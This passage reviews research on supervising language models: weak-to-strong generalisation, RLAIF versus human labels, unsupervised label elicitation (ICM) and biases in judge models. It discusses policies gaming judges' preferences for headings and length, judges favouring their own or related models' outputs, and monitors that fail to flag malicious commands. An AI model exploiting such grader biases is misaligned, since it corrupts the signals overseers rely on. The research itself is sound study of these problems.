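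Most requests to a language model have no such check, and substitutes can fail. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes "likes", which are close to the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used. Users presumably often gave those ratings before seeing how the advice turned out. Instead of likes alone, Silver and Sutton suggest a learned reward that combines many measurements according to the user's goal and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, includes the objection that such a reward may still fail for extreme actions after developers have fixed it for the great majority of familiar ones.

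The argument also assumes that a policy learns exactly what raters reward. A capable model might instead learn the rule the raters were trying to apply and follow it more reliably than they do.

### Whether a stronger student copies the mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested that possibility by training large models on labels from much smaller ones. A small model's errors are systematic, so they resemble shared human errors more than random slips. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels that the student closes when trained on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time and the student would reach 75% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% on the supervisor's labels has a PGR of $(70-65)/(75-65) = 0.5$, roughly GPT-4's result on the language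 tasks. With a PGR of 0.1, which is typical of reward modelling, the student would reach 66%.

Burns and colleagues also measured how much of the supervisor's error the student copied. If the two agree more often than the supervisor is correct, they must share some mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 65% of examples and the student agrees with it on 75%, they share a mistake on at least 10%. On every type of task, simple training often produced agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

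Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. In further tests with artificial supervisors, students generalised better when the errors were hard to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so students may generalise less well from human supervision. A large model is unlikely to have learned how a small model goes wrong, but it was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who share the evaluators' misconceptions.

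The benefits of the remedies varied by task. Using correct labels to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but a developer without correct labels cannot do this. Training through a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but gave small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

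*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student classifier's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. For regression, it proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount their predictions differ.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with scarce data, noisy rewards or self-supervised substitutes for a correctness check. In models that generalised, training reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly had memorised the training data. The best predictor of generalisation was whether a model's written steps supported its final answer before reinforcement learning began.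 The diversity of its outputs did not predict generalisation. Llama 3.2 3B at first failed to generalise in all three settings, but succeeded in all three after further pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on explicit reasoning. Whether a model can learn from a poor signal can therefore depend on its earlier training. These results are only indirect evidence about errors that human evaluators share, because noisy rewards need not contain a shared error.

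### An attempt to prove the ceiling

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims to prove that a model trained on human signals keeps a minimum level of error however large it becomes. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the true answer, $Y^*$, and the human signal about it, $S$, which may be a label, a ranking, a demonstration or curated text. First, training provides information about $Y^*$ only through $S$. Second, with enough data, training finds a model that fits $S$ as well as possible. Third, every model that fits $S$ best is worse on the true task than the best available model, by at least some amount $\gamma_H > 0$.

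The theorem then states that the trained model's excess error is at least $\gamma_H$. The last assumption already contains this conclusion, and the proof adds only that training converges to the models the assumption describes. Whether human labels have such a gap remains an empirical question.

A version based on causal models has more content. Suppose labellers respond in exactly the same way to sound proofs and to a certain kind of flawed proof, and 40% of the proofs they see are flawed. Their labels then contain nothing that separates the two. A learner with no other source of information will misclassify at least 40% of them, which is what it gets by calling them all sound. An information-theoretic version uses the inequality

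$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \;\le\; I(Y^*;S)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the trained model's parameters and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training cannot extract more about the truth than the signal contains. If the signal contains less than the task requires, some error must remain.

Two of Rodriguez Dominguez's wider claims do not hold. He counts random annotation noise as part of the floor, but noise that averages to zero for every input creates no floor under squared error with unlimited data, because the model that best fits the noisy labels is then the true one. He also concludes that in RLHF any bias that varies between policies leads to a worse optimum. This fails when, for example, two answers have true values of 1 and 0 and raters overrate only the better one, by half a point. The bias differs between the answers, but the better answer still ranks first.

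The assumption that all information passes through $S$ matters most. Burns and colleagues' student models, for instance, also drew on their pretraining. If $S$ includes the pretraining text, as Rodriguez Dominguez's definition allows, it contains far more than any labeller knows, and we can infer little from the theorem about a ceiling set by labellers.

He allows that running a program, retrieving documents or using tools can add information about $Y^*$ that people did not supply. Such information can lower the floor, and a signal that determines $Y^*$ removes it. Scores from another model can reduce noise, but in his account they add no fundamentally new information.

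His experiments do little to support this. On real preference data, three small reward models trained on human labels alone chose the preferred answer in 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of pairs. Adding a language model's likelihood scores raised the figures to 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%. All six are below the 50% expected from guessing. Flipping 40% of the human labels lowered the first figure by only one percentage point, which suggests that the model had learned almost nothing from them. These results look more like a fault in the set-up than a limit on human supervision.

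On grade-school maths problems, a human-style reward model alone picked the correct solution from a pair 69.6% of the time. Combining it with an equally weighted check of the final answer raised this to 98.3%. The check alone scored 100%, because the correct solution was defined as the one with the correct final answer.

### Experts and the price of their time

Replacing hurried annotators with specialists should remove some shared errors, as long as the specialists still know better than the model. *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* (The Decoder) reports results from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, which uses about 48,000 scoring criteria. Physicians could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians who wrote without assistance scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models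 GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, which did the grading, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The model and the physicians could still both favor a certain style of answer.

A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians scored 59.0. Outside that workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. OpenAI built this test too. About a third of its examples came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses, which probably made it harder for the models than everyday use.

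Judging by these scores, training one of the stronger models to imitate answers that physicians write from scratch would probably lower its score. The scores are weaker evidence about preference labels, because the physicians on HealthBench Professional wrote their own answers and did not judge or correct a model's. A doctor who writes a less complete answer may still notice a dangerous dose in a better one. The 2025 editing results are more relevant, and they suggest that as models have improved, physicians have become less able to improve the models' answers by rewriting them.

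Expert judgement is also slow. In a 2024 OpenAI project on code review, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about fifty minutes to write one critique. At that rate, reviewing one answer to each of the 33,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' rankings would take one person 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a three-minute verdict on a reading question and up to $9 for a ten-minute verdict on a program. At $9 each, 33,000 verdicts would cost $297,000.

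To reduce shared errors, developers have to pay for labels from people with more time, more knowledge or better tools.

### Helping evaluators to see more

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes comments on the mistakes in an answer. People cannot easily judge a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the code, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, knowing at least one error that a good critique should mention. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and then trained CriticGPT against it.

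Contractors preferred critiques by the model CriticGPT to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found many more bugs than human reviewers did in code where bugs had been inserted. McAleese and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, and to a lesser extent to the reviewers' unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

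They next ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human annotator had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second annotators who rechecked flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helps, because the 24% applies only to answers it had flagged, and a reviewer who reads a confident critique may accept a false one.

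CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real errors but also contained more false claims. Contractors who started from the model's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model, but more than people working unaided. Nobody knew which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false ones would produce the best training labels.

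McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from assisted contractors because doing so would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but noted that this could fail if critics introduce new, consistent biases while removing old ones. For example, a critique that describes a nonexistent bug could mislead every annotator who reads it. Wen and colleagues add that most research on assisted evaluation has not tested its methods on subtle errors that mislead people, the kind their own training produced.

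## Human labels compared with labels made by models

If people share errors that more labels cannot remove, a developer might get better labels from a model. Researchers can test this by keeping the prompts, the pairs of answers and the training method fixed, and changing only whether a person or a model picks the better answer. Training on a model's choices is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer with a language model's estimate, so the result depends on how closely the two match and on how the model's bias affects training. An influential early version, Constitutional AI (2022), trained its reward model on a mixture of human and model preferences, so it could not separate the effects of the two kinds of label.

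### The same pairs with a different labeller

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and model labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They used three sets of pairs that people had already labelled: Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, and two sets of conversations from Anthropic, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The large version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs again. The team then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's, and trained a policy against each. All the reward models and policies started from the smallest PaLM 2.

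The team labelled each pair of summaries by asking PaLM 2 to write out its reasoning and then answer "1" or "2" for the better summary. They recorded the probability of each answer, so a label could be 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65.

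Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers.

| How often evaluators preferred the first policy | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on model labels, against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels, against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Trained on model labels, against trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

The gaps between training on human labels and training on model labels are too small to be statistically significant, except in harmless dialogue. For that task, evaluators judged each answer separately and rated 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on model labels.

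PaLM 2 disagreed with the human harmlessness labels on more than a quarter of pairs, yet people judged the policy trained with its labels safer. Many of the disagreements may have been labelling errors by people, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The harmless rate also does not measure helpfulness, so a policy could raise it by giving evasive answers.

The experiment changed the information in each label as well as the labeller. A human label recorded only which response was preferred, while a label from PaLM 2 also recorded how close the comparison was. Some of the model's success may come from that extra detail.

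When choosing between summaries, PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice 78% of the time, which Lee and colleagues compare with agreement of 73–77% between humans. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

Human evaluators judged the final results in all of these tests. The results show that a model's labels can substitute for human ones, at less than a tenth of the cost by the team's estimate. They can't show whether training on either kind of label would improve a policy beyond what human evaluators can recognise.

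### Labellers no larger than the policy

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it supervised, so the policy might have improved only by picking up a stronger model's knowledge. To check, Lee and colleagues had the smallest PaLM 2 label the summaries. Its labels matched the human choice only 62.7% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the mid-sized version. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large labeller (p = 0.07).

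If the labeller's errors were random, they would average out, which would explain why such a poor labeller did so well. If we treat agreement with people as accuracy, the $1/(2p-1)^2$ rule implies that a developer needs about five times as many labels at 62.7% accuracy as at 78%. The summary dataset has tens of thousands of pairs, which may have been enough for either labeller. Label quality still mattered in another test, where the team trained two policies on different sets of labels. The set that matched human choices more closely produced a significantly better policy, though two policies are weak evidence for a general rule.

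The team also tried doing without a reward model. In this variant, the small PaLM 2 rates every new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is the average rating weighted by probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

A rater that assigns a probability of one half each to 7 and 8 therefore gives a score of 7.5, which the team rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, they preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of the policy trained through a reward model with the same small labeller. A reward model is trained on answers written before the policy's training starts, so it can become outdated as the policy changes, whereas the rater scores each new answer directly.

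For helpful dialogue, the rater and the starting policy were the same model, with the same weights. This stage of training had no supervisor more knowledgeable than the policy, yet people judged the policy's answers to be better afterwards. The model could evidently distinguish some of its better answers from its worse ones.

### Mixing human and model labels

Human and model labels might complement each other if they contain different mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried combining them and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer work from 2026 that combines a small set of high-quality human labels with a large set of biased model labels, and proves that the method can recover human preferences under stated conditions.

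Adding model labels to a small set of human labels helps most when the two already match closely. Suppose a model picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People have also labelled 500 of those pairs, on which the model picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people 60%. Subtracting the 10-point difference from the model's overall figure removes its bias towards length. If the model and the people disagree on 22% of pairs, as PaLM 2 Large and the annotators did on summaries, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points, so the 10,000 model labels add almost nothing. If they disagreed on only 12% of pairs, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points, the same as with 1,000 human labels alone. A more sophisticated correction would reduce these errors somewhat.

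*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes reward models trained on preference data that people and models curated together. On a private test set labelled by people, the 1.7-billion-parameter model matched the human choice 71.0% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 81.2%. A policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained against an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The two reward models differed in data and base model as well as labelling process, so the gain can't be credited to the labels alone.

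Comparisons between whole datasets have the same weakness, because the datasets usually differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labellers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, compares policies across a wide variety of preference datasets. The training method matters too. As the paper points out, DPO learns from fixed pairs, while PPO scores answers that the current policy generates, so the same labels may be more useful to one method than to the other.

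### Labels from a pretrained model alone

PaLM 2 had already learned to follow instructions before it labelled anything. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get labels from a pretrained model with no post-training. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assumes that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as correctness and helpfulness from text, but lacks a way to select one concept and apply it to every example.

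ICM turns each task into claims to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". It looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, this mutual predictability is

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

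To compute one term, the method prompts the pretrained model $\theta$ with all the other claims and their labels as examples, then takes the probability that the model gives to the remaining claim's label.

Marking everything true would make the labels very predictable and quite useless. ICM therefore also applies a simple rule of logic that the developer supplies. Two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts against the labels in the overall score:

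$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

### Three labels worked by hand

The right answer to the earlier apple problem is 3. Claim 1 is that each person gets 3 apples, and claim 2 is that each gets 4. Claim 3 is about another problem and correctly gives ten pens minus four as six. The probabilities below are invented, for a model that tends to repeat whatever labels are in its prompt.

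| Labels for claims 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of each label given the other two | $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ at $\alpha=1$ | $U$ at $\alpha=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.72 | 2 | −2.72 | −38.1 |
| true, false, true | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | −1.36 | 0 | −1.36 | −68.1 |
| false, true, true | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 | −3.51 | 0 | −3.51 | −175.3 |
| false, false, true | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | −2.66 | 0 | −2.66 | −133.0 |

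In the first row, claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and the formula counts the pair once in each order, so the penalty is 2. For the second row, the first term is $\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.4 + \ln 0.8 = -1.36$. The correct labelling has the highest score when $\alpha = 1$, but the all-true labelling does when $\alpha = 50$, the value Wen and colleagues start from, because the penalty is then too small to change the result.

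In practice, maximising the score alone also left many contradictions, so the team added a separate repair step. When two labels contradict each other, the algorithm compares the consistent ways to label that pair and selects the one with the highest score. In this example, it labels claim 1 true and claim 2 false at either value of $\alpha$.

With 2,000 claims there are far too many possible labellings to try them all, whereas three claims have only eight. The search therefore starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it whichever label the model finds more likely given the other labels. It then repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score $U$. The search keeps any change that raises the score, and it keeps a change that lowers the score by an amount $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The "temperature"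 $T$ at step $n$ is $10/(1 + 0.99\ln n)$, down to a small minimum. The search thus keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the first step and about 6% of the time at the hundredth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps it escape a poor start. When the team made all the initial labels wrong on one task, final accuracy fell only moderately.

Coherent labels can be false, but *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why they are often true. A language model is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, so a good fit does not identify the right rule. Coherence adds a preference for labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, which is closer to the process that generated the data than any other prior available in practice. The argument depends on what the pretraining text contains, because a misconception common in human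 writing can also be coherent.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3 models, using about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of the three main tasks. The GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is right, and the TruthfulQA task is to judge whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The fourth task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. The team also labelled each example with GPT-4o, taking the majority of ten samples.

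| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one human label each) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Alpaca is the only one of these datasets where ICM beat the reference labels, and its ground truth is also human judgement. The team scored every model against the majority vote of four people, while the human training labels came from one annotator per pair. Models trained on ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority's choice better than models trained on the single-annotator labels. Random noise in the roughly 2,000 human labels could explain this, and a larger set would average it out. The result doesn't show that ICM found better answers than people can recognise, because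 a mistake shared by most of the four would count as correct.

GPT-4o's labels did no better than human labels on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to post-train GPT-4o may limit how well it judges helpfulness. If so, the limits of the human data would have carried over to the model's labels, but a difference of 0.3 points between two averages is weak evidence for this.

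Gender prediction gives the clearest evidence that human competence does not limit model performance, because the writers' own reports of their gender provide the correct labels. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on the 48 training pairs, barely better than guessing. A model prompted with their labels did far worse than one prompted with ICM's. Labels from people who cannot do a task contain almost no information about it, whereas the pretrained model had apparently learned the relevant patterns from text.

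### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used ICM on Anthropic's models. A production example can be thousands of words long, so hundreds of them can't fit in one prompt. A scalable version of ICM therefore divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses it to relabel the part left out. The team labelled 5,000 pairs this way with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and trained an assistant against that reward model. They trained a second assistant the same way, using production-grade human labels instead.

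The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, and it learned faster. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, and the paper does not report how Anthropic trained that model. If it was trained mostly on human labels, its scores may have favoured the assistant trained on similar labels, which would make the other assistant's equal average more impressive. If model-made labels played a large part, the scores could have favoured the assistant trained without human labels. Nobody reported a human comparison of the two assistants.

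RewardBench, a public set of comparisons, provided a more independent test of the reward models. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels gave better results on average. On two hard categories, difficult chat and maths, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so good human labels evidently taught it something that ICM had failed to elicit.

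When human labels were scarce, however, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert labels may therefore do better with labels generated by the model itself, at least on comparisons the model can already judge well.

### Simpler methods and more labels

In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of this success depends on ICM's elaborate search. Adding examples with random labels to the prompt closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of the level reached with correct labels. Apparently the examples mostly show the model what kind of question to answer and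 in what format. Random labels worked less well on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels.

The team also tried bootstrapping, which takes little compute and uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. When the team removed contradictions after each round, bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. A mentor of the follow-up project became more doubtful that mutual predictability is essential, according to the discussion under *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a post announcing ICM. However, bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since every new label depends on the earlier ones.

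Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA result, because the task's consistency rule requires answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, four answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the largest European city that does not host a national government, and the dataset marks them all false. A model that recognises only the Rome answer as false then gets the other three right as well. ICM therefore had outside information when it nearly matched correct labels on TruthfulQA. The GSM8K rule does not have this flaw because it compares only the numerical answers.

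On Alpaca, the accuracy of labels from the published ICM code rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the code had finished 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop. The method can work, since the original team repeated its experiments several times and one member reproduced the findings with separate code, but it may be fragile.

The amount of training data changed the comparison most. Increasing it from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved the results of fine-tuning on the reference labels by around 10 percentage points on both GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at the larger size. They argue that a small training run brings out what the model already knows, while a large one also teaches it new things, which only outside labels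 can do.

### When the model latches on to the wrong concept

ICM cannot learn a preference that only the developer knows. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The pretrained model's judgments of poem quality don't depend on mentions of the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. A person who knew the preference could have conveyed it with a few labels. Human labels therefore convey what someone wants, as well as facts that a model might judge more accurately.

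In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama to compare answers about images without any human preference labels. For captions, the model wrote a description and then a version with deliberate errors, so the team knew which was better. For questions with short answers, they paired the model's most frequent answer with a different one. Over four rounds, average accuracy across three categories of one benchmark rose from 0.383 to 0.538. Accuracy on safety comparisons in a second benchmark rose only from 0.317 to 0.329, possibly because captions with a wrong colour or number teach a judge little about what makes an answer unsafe.

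A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a clear concept but the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke this. They tested bootstrapped prompting and several probes of the model's internal activations, but not ICM. In one dataset, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding stray punctuation to one solution had a smaller effect, usually under 5 points, and changing the tense had an even smaller one.

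They also used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Such labels would pass a consistency check, since claims sorted by politics can be consistent with one another.

Other failures came from the mix of examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data that was at least 99% safe, a realistic proportion for rare attacks, then had them separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from this data exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached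 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. On a mixture of maths claims and political opinions, every unsupervised method assigned about the same confidence to both.

Combining several methods helped in some of these tests but solved none of the problems reliably. The researchers could see the failures because they had the correct labels. A developer would have no correct labels for a task beyond human ability, where unsupervised labels would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then keep failing unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

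## Judge models: competence, bias and dependence on the owner

A developer who elicits labels from a pretrained model may not notice when the labels reflect the wrong concept. Many developers instead have a separate, usually stronger model do the grading. They use its verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes.

### From a verdict to a reward

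A judge model can score one answer or choose between two. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their scoring judges pick an integer from 0 to 9, and the reward is a probability-weighted average like the one Lee and colleagues used. With their pairwise judges, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of the other answers it beats.

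The judge may explain its verdict in detail, but the policy receives only the score. Training reinforces whatever raised that score, which may be correctness, tone or layout. For example, if the policy makes four attempts at the apple problem, the judge might give 7 to two plain correct solutions, 9 to a correct solution with headings, and 3 to a wrong one. Under GRPO, the plain solutions each get an advantage of +0.23, the one with headings +1.15 and the wrong one −1.61, so training mostly makes the wrong solution less likely.

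Later the policy always gets the problem right. Three plain solutions score 7 and one with headings scores 9, so the plain ones get advantages of −0.58 and the other gets +1.73. Training now makes plain correct solutions less likely. The judge's preference for headings had little effect while some answers were wrong, but it determines the whole update once they are all correct.

### Grading what the judge cannot solve

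When a judge model can solve a problem, it can compare each answer with its own solution. Otherwise, it has to go by whether the argument looks sound, much like the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question, using 160 business and finance questions and 1,200 answers that people had graded. Without a reference answer, judges agreed closely with the human graders only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judge a correct reference written by a person largely removed the problem. A reference written by the judge can't do this, because it contains the judge's own mistake on the questions the judge gets wrong.

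Giving the judge reference answers reintroduces human labour, but less than labelling requires, because one correct answer to a prompt can help the judge grade every attempt the policy makes at it, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. The method works better for questions with a definite answer than for a request for a poem, where a good response need not resemble the reference.

Law provides a similar case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90%. When a language model graded exam answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about current judges, but the policies that need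 grading have also improved. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue in *JudgeBench* (2025) that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

The problem may be worse in training than in a test of finished models. A prompt provides no training signal in GRPO if every answer to it gets the same reward, so the most useful prompts are those the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the judge is about as capable as the policy, many of these prompts are probably hard for it to judge too, so its verdicts would be least reliable on the prompts that most affect training.

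### Self-preference and related models

Judges also respond to things other than quality. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, review evidence that models rate their own outputs above those of other models, and that they favour longer answers and answers containing lists, whatever their quality. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that verdicts also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt, and notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat verdicts as true or correct them only roughly.

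Self-preference affects training differently from evaluation. When a judge compares its own answers with those of another company's model, favouring its own can change which answer wins. In GRPO, the same policy writes every answer in a group, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. The bias has an effect only if some answers resemble the judge's style more than others do, in which case training pulls the policy towards that style.

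Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a less obvious version, in which the judge grades a student trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. The judge may then recognise its own habits of wording and format in the student's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. Two students then competed, with each student's teacher taking a turn as judge. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when teacher $j$ judges, and $\bar W_i$ the student's average under the two judges. The preference leakage score is

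$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-\bar W_1}{\bar W_1} + \frac{W_{22}-\bar W_2}{\bar W_2}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means changing the judge made no difference on average.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
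|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These figures average over two benchmarks. The first score in the table would result if each student won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other student's teacher. Many published improvements are smaller than that difference, so a developer who trains on one model's answers and then uses the same model as the judge may report a gain that another judge would not confirm.

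The scores near zero may mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both judge each other's students fairly, or that they have the same preferences. The score measures only the difference between two judges, so it can't detect a bias they share. In further tests, Li and colleagues found the most leakage in the smallest students, possibly because small models learn little from their teachers except repeated surface features. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model.

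A comparison in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial work, is more reassuring. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both graded answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. On the accuracy of research into financial obligations, the two judges ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.944. Opus scored Haiku, its smaller relative, only 0.037 higher than GPT-5.2 did. Favouritism of that size could not explain the gap between Haiku's score of 0.41 and the leading system's 0.77. The result covers only one metric on one task, and the answers were probably easier to check than an essay.

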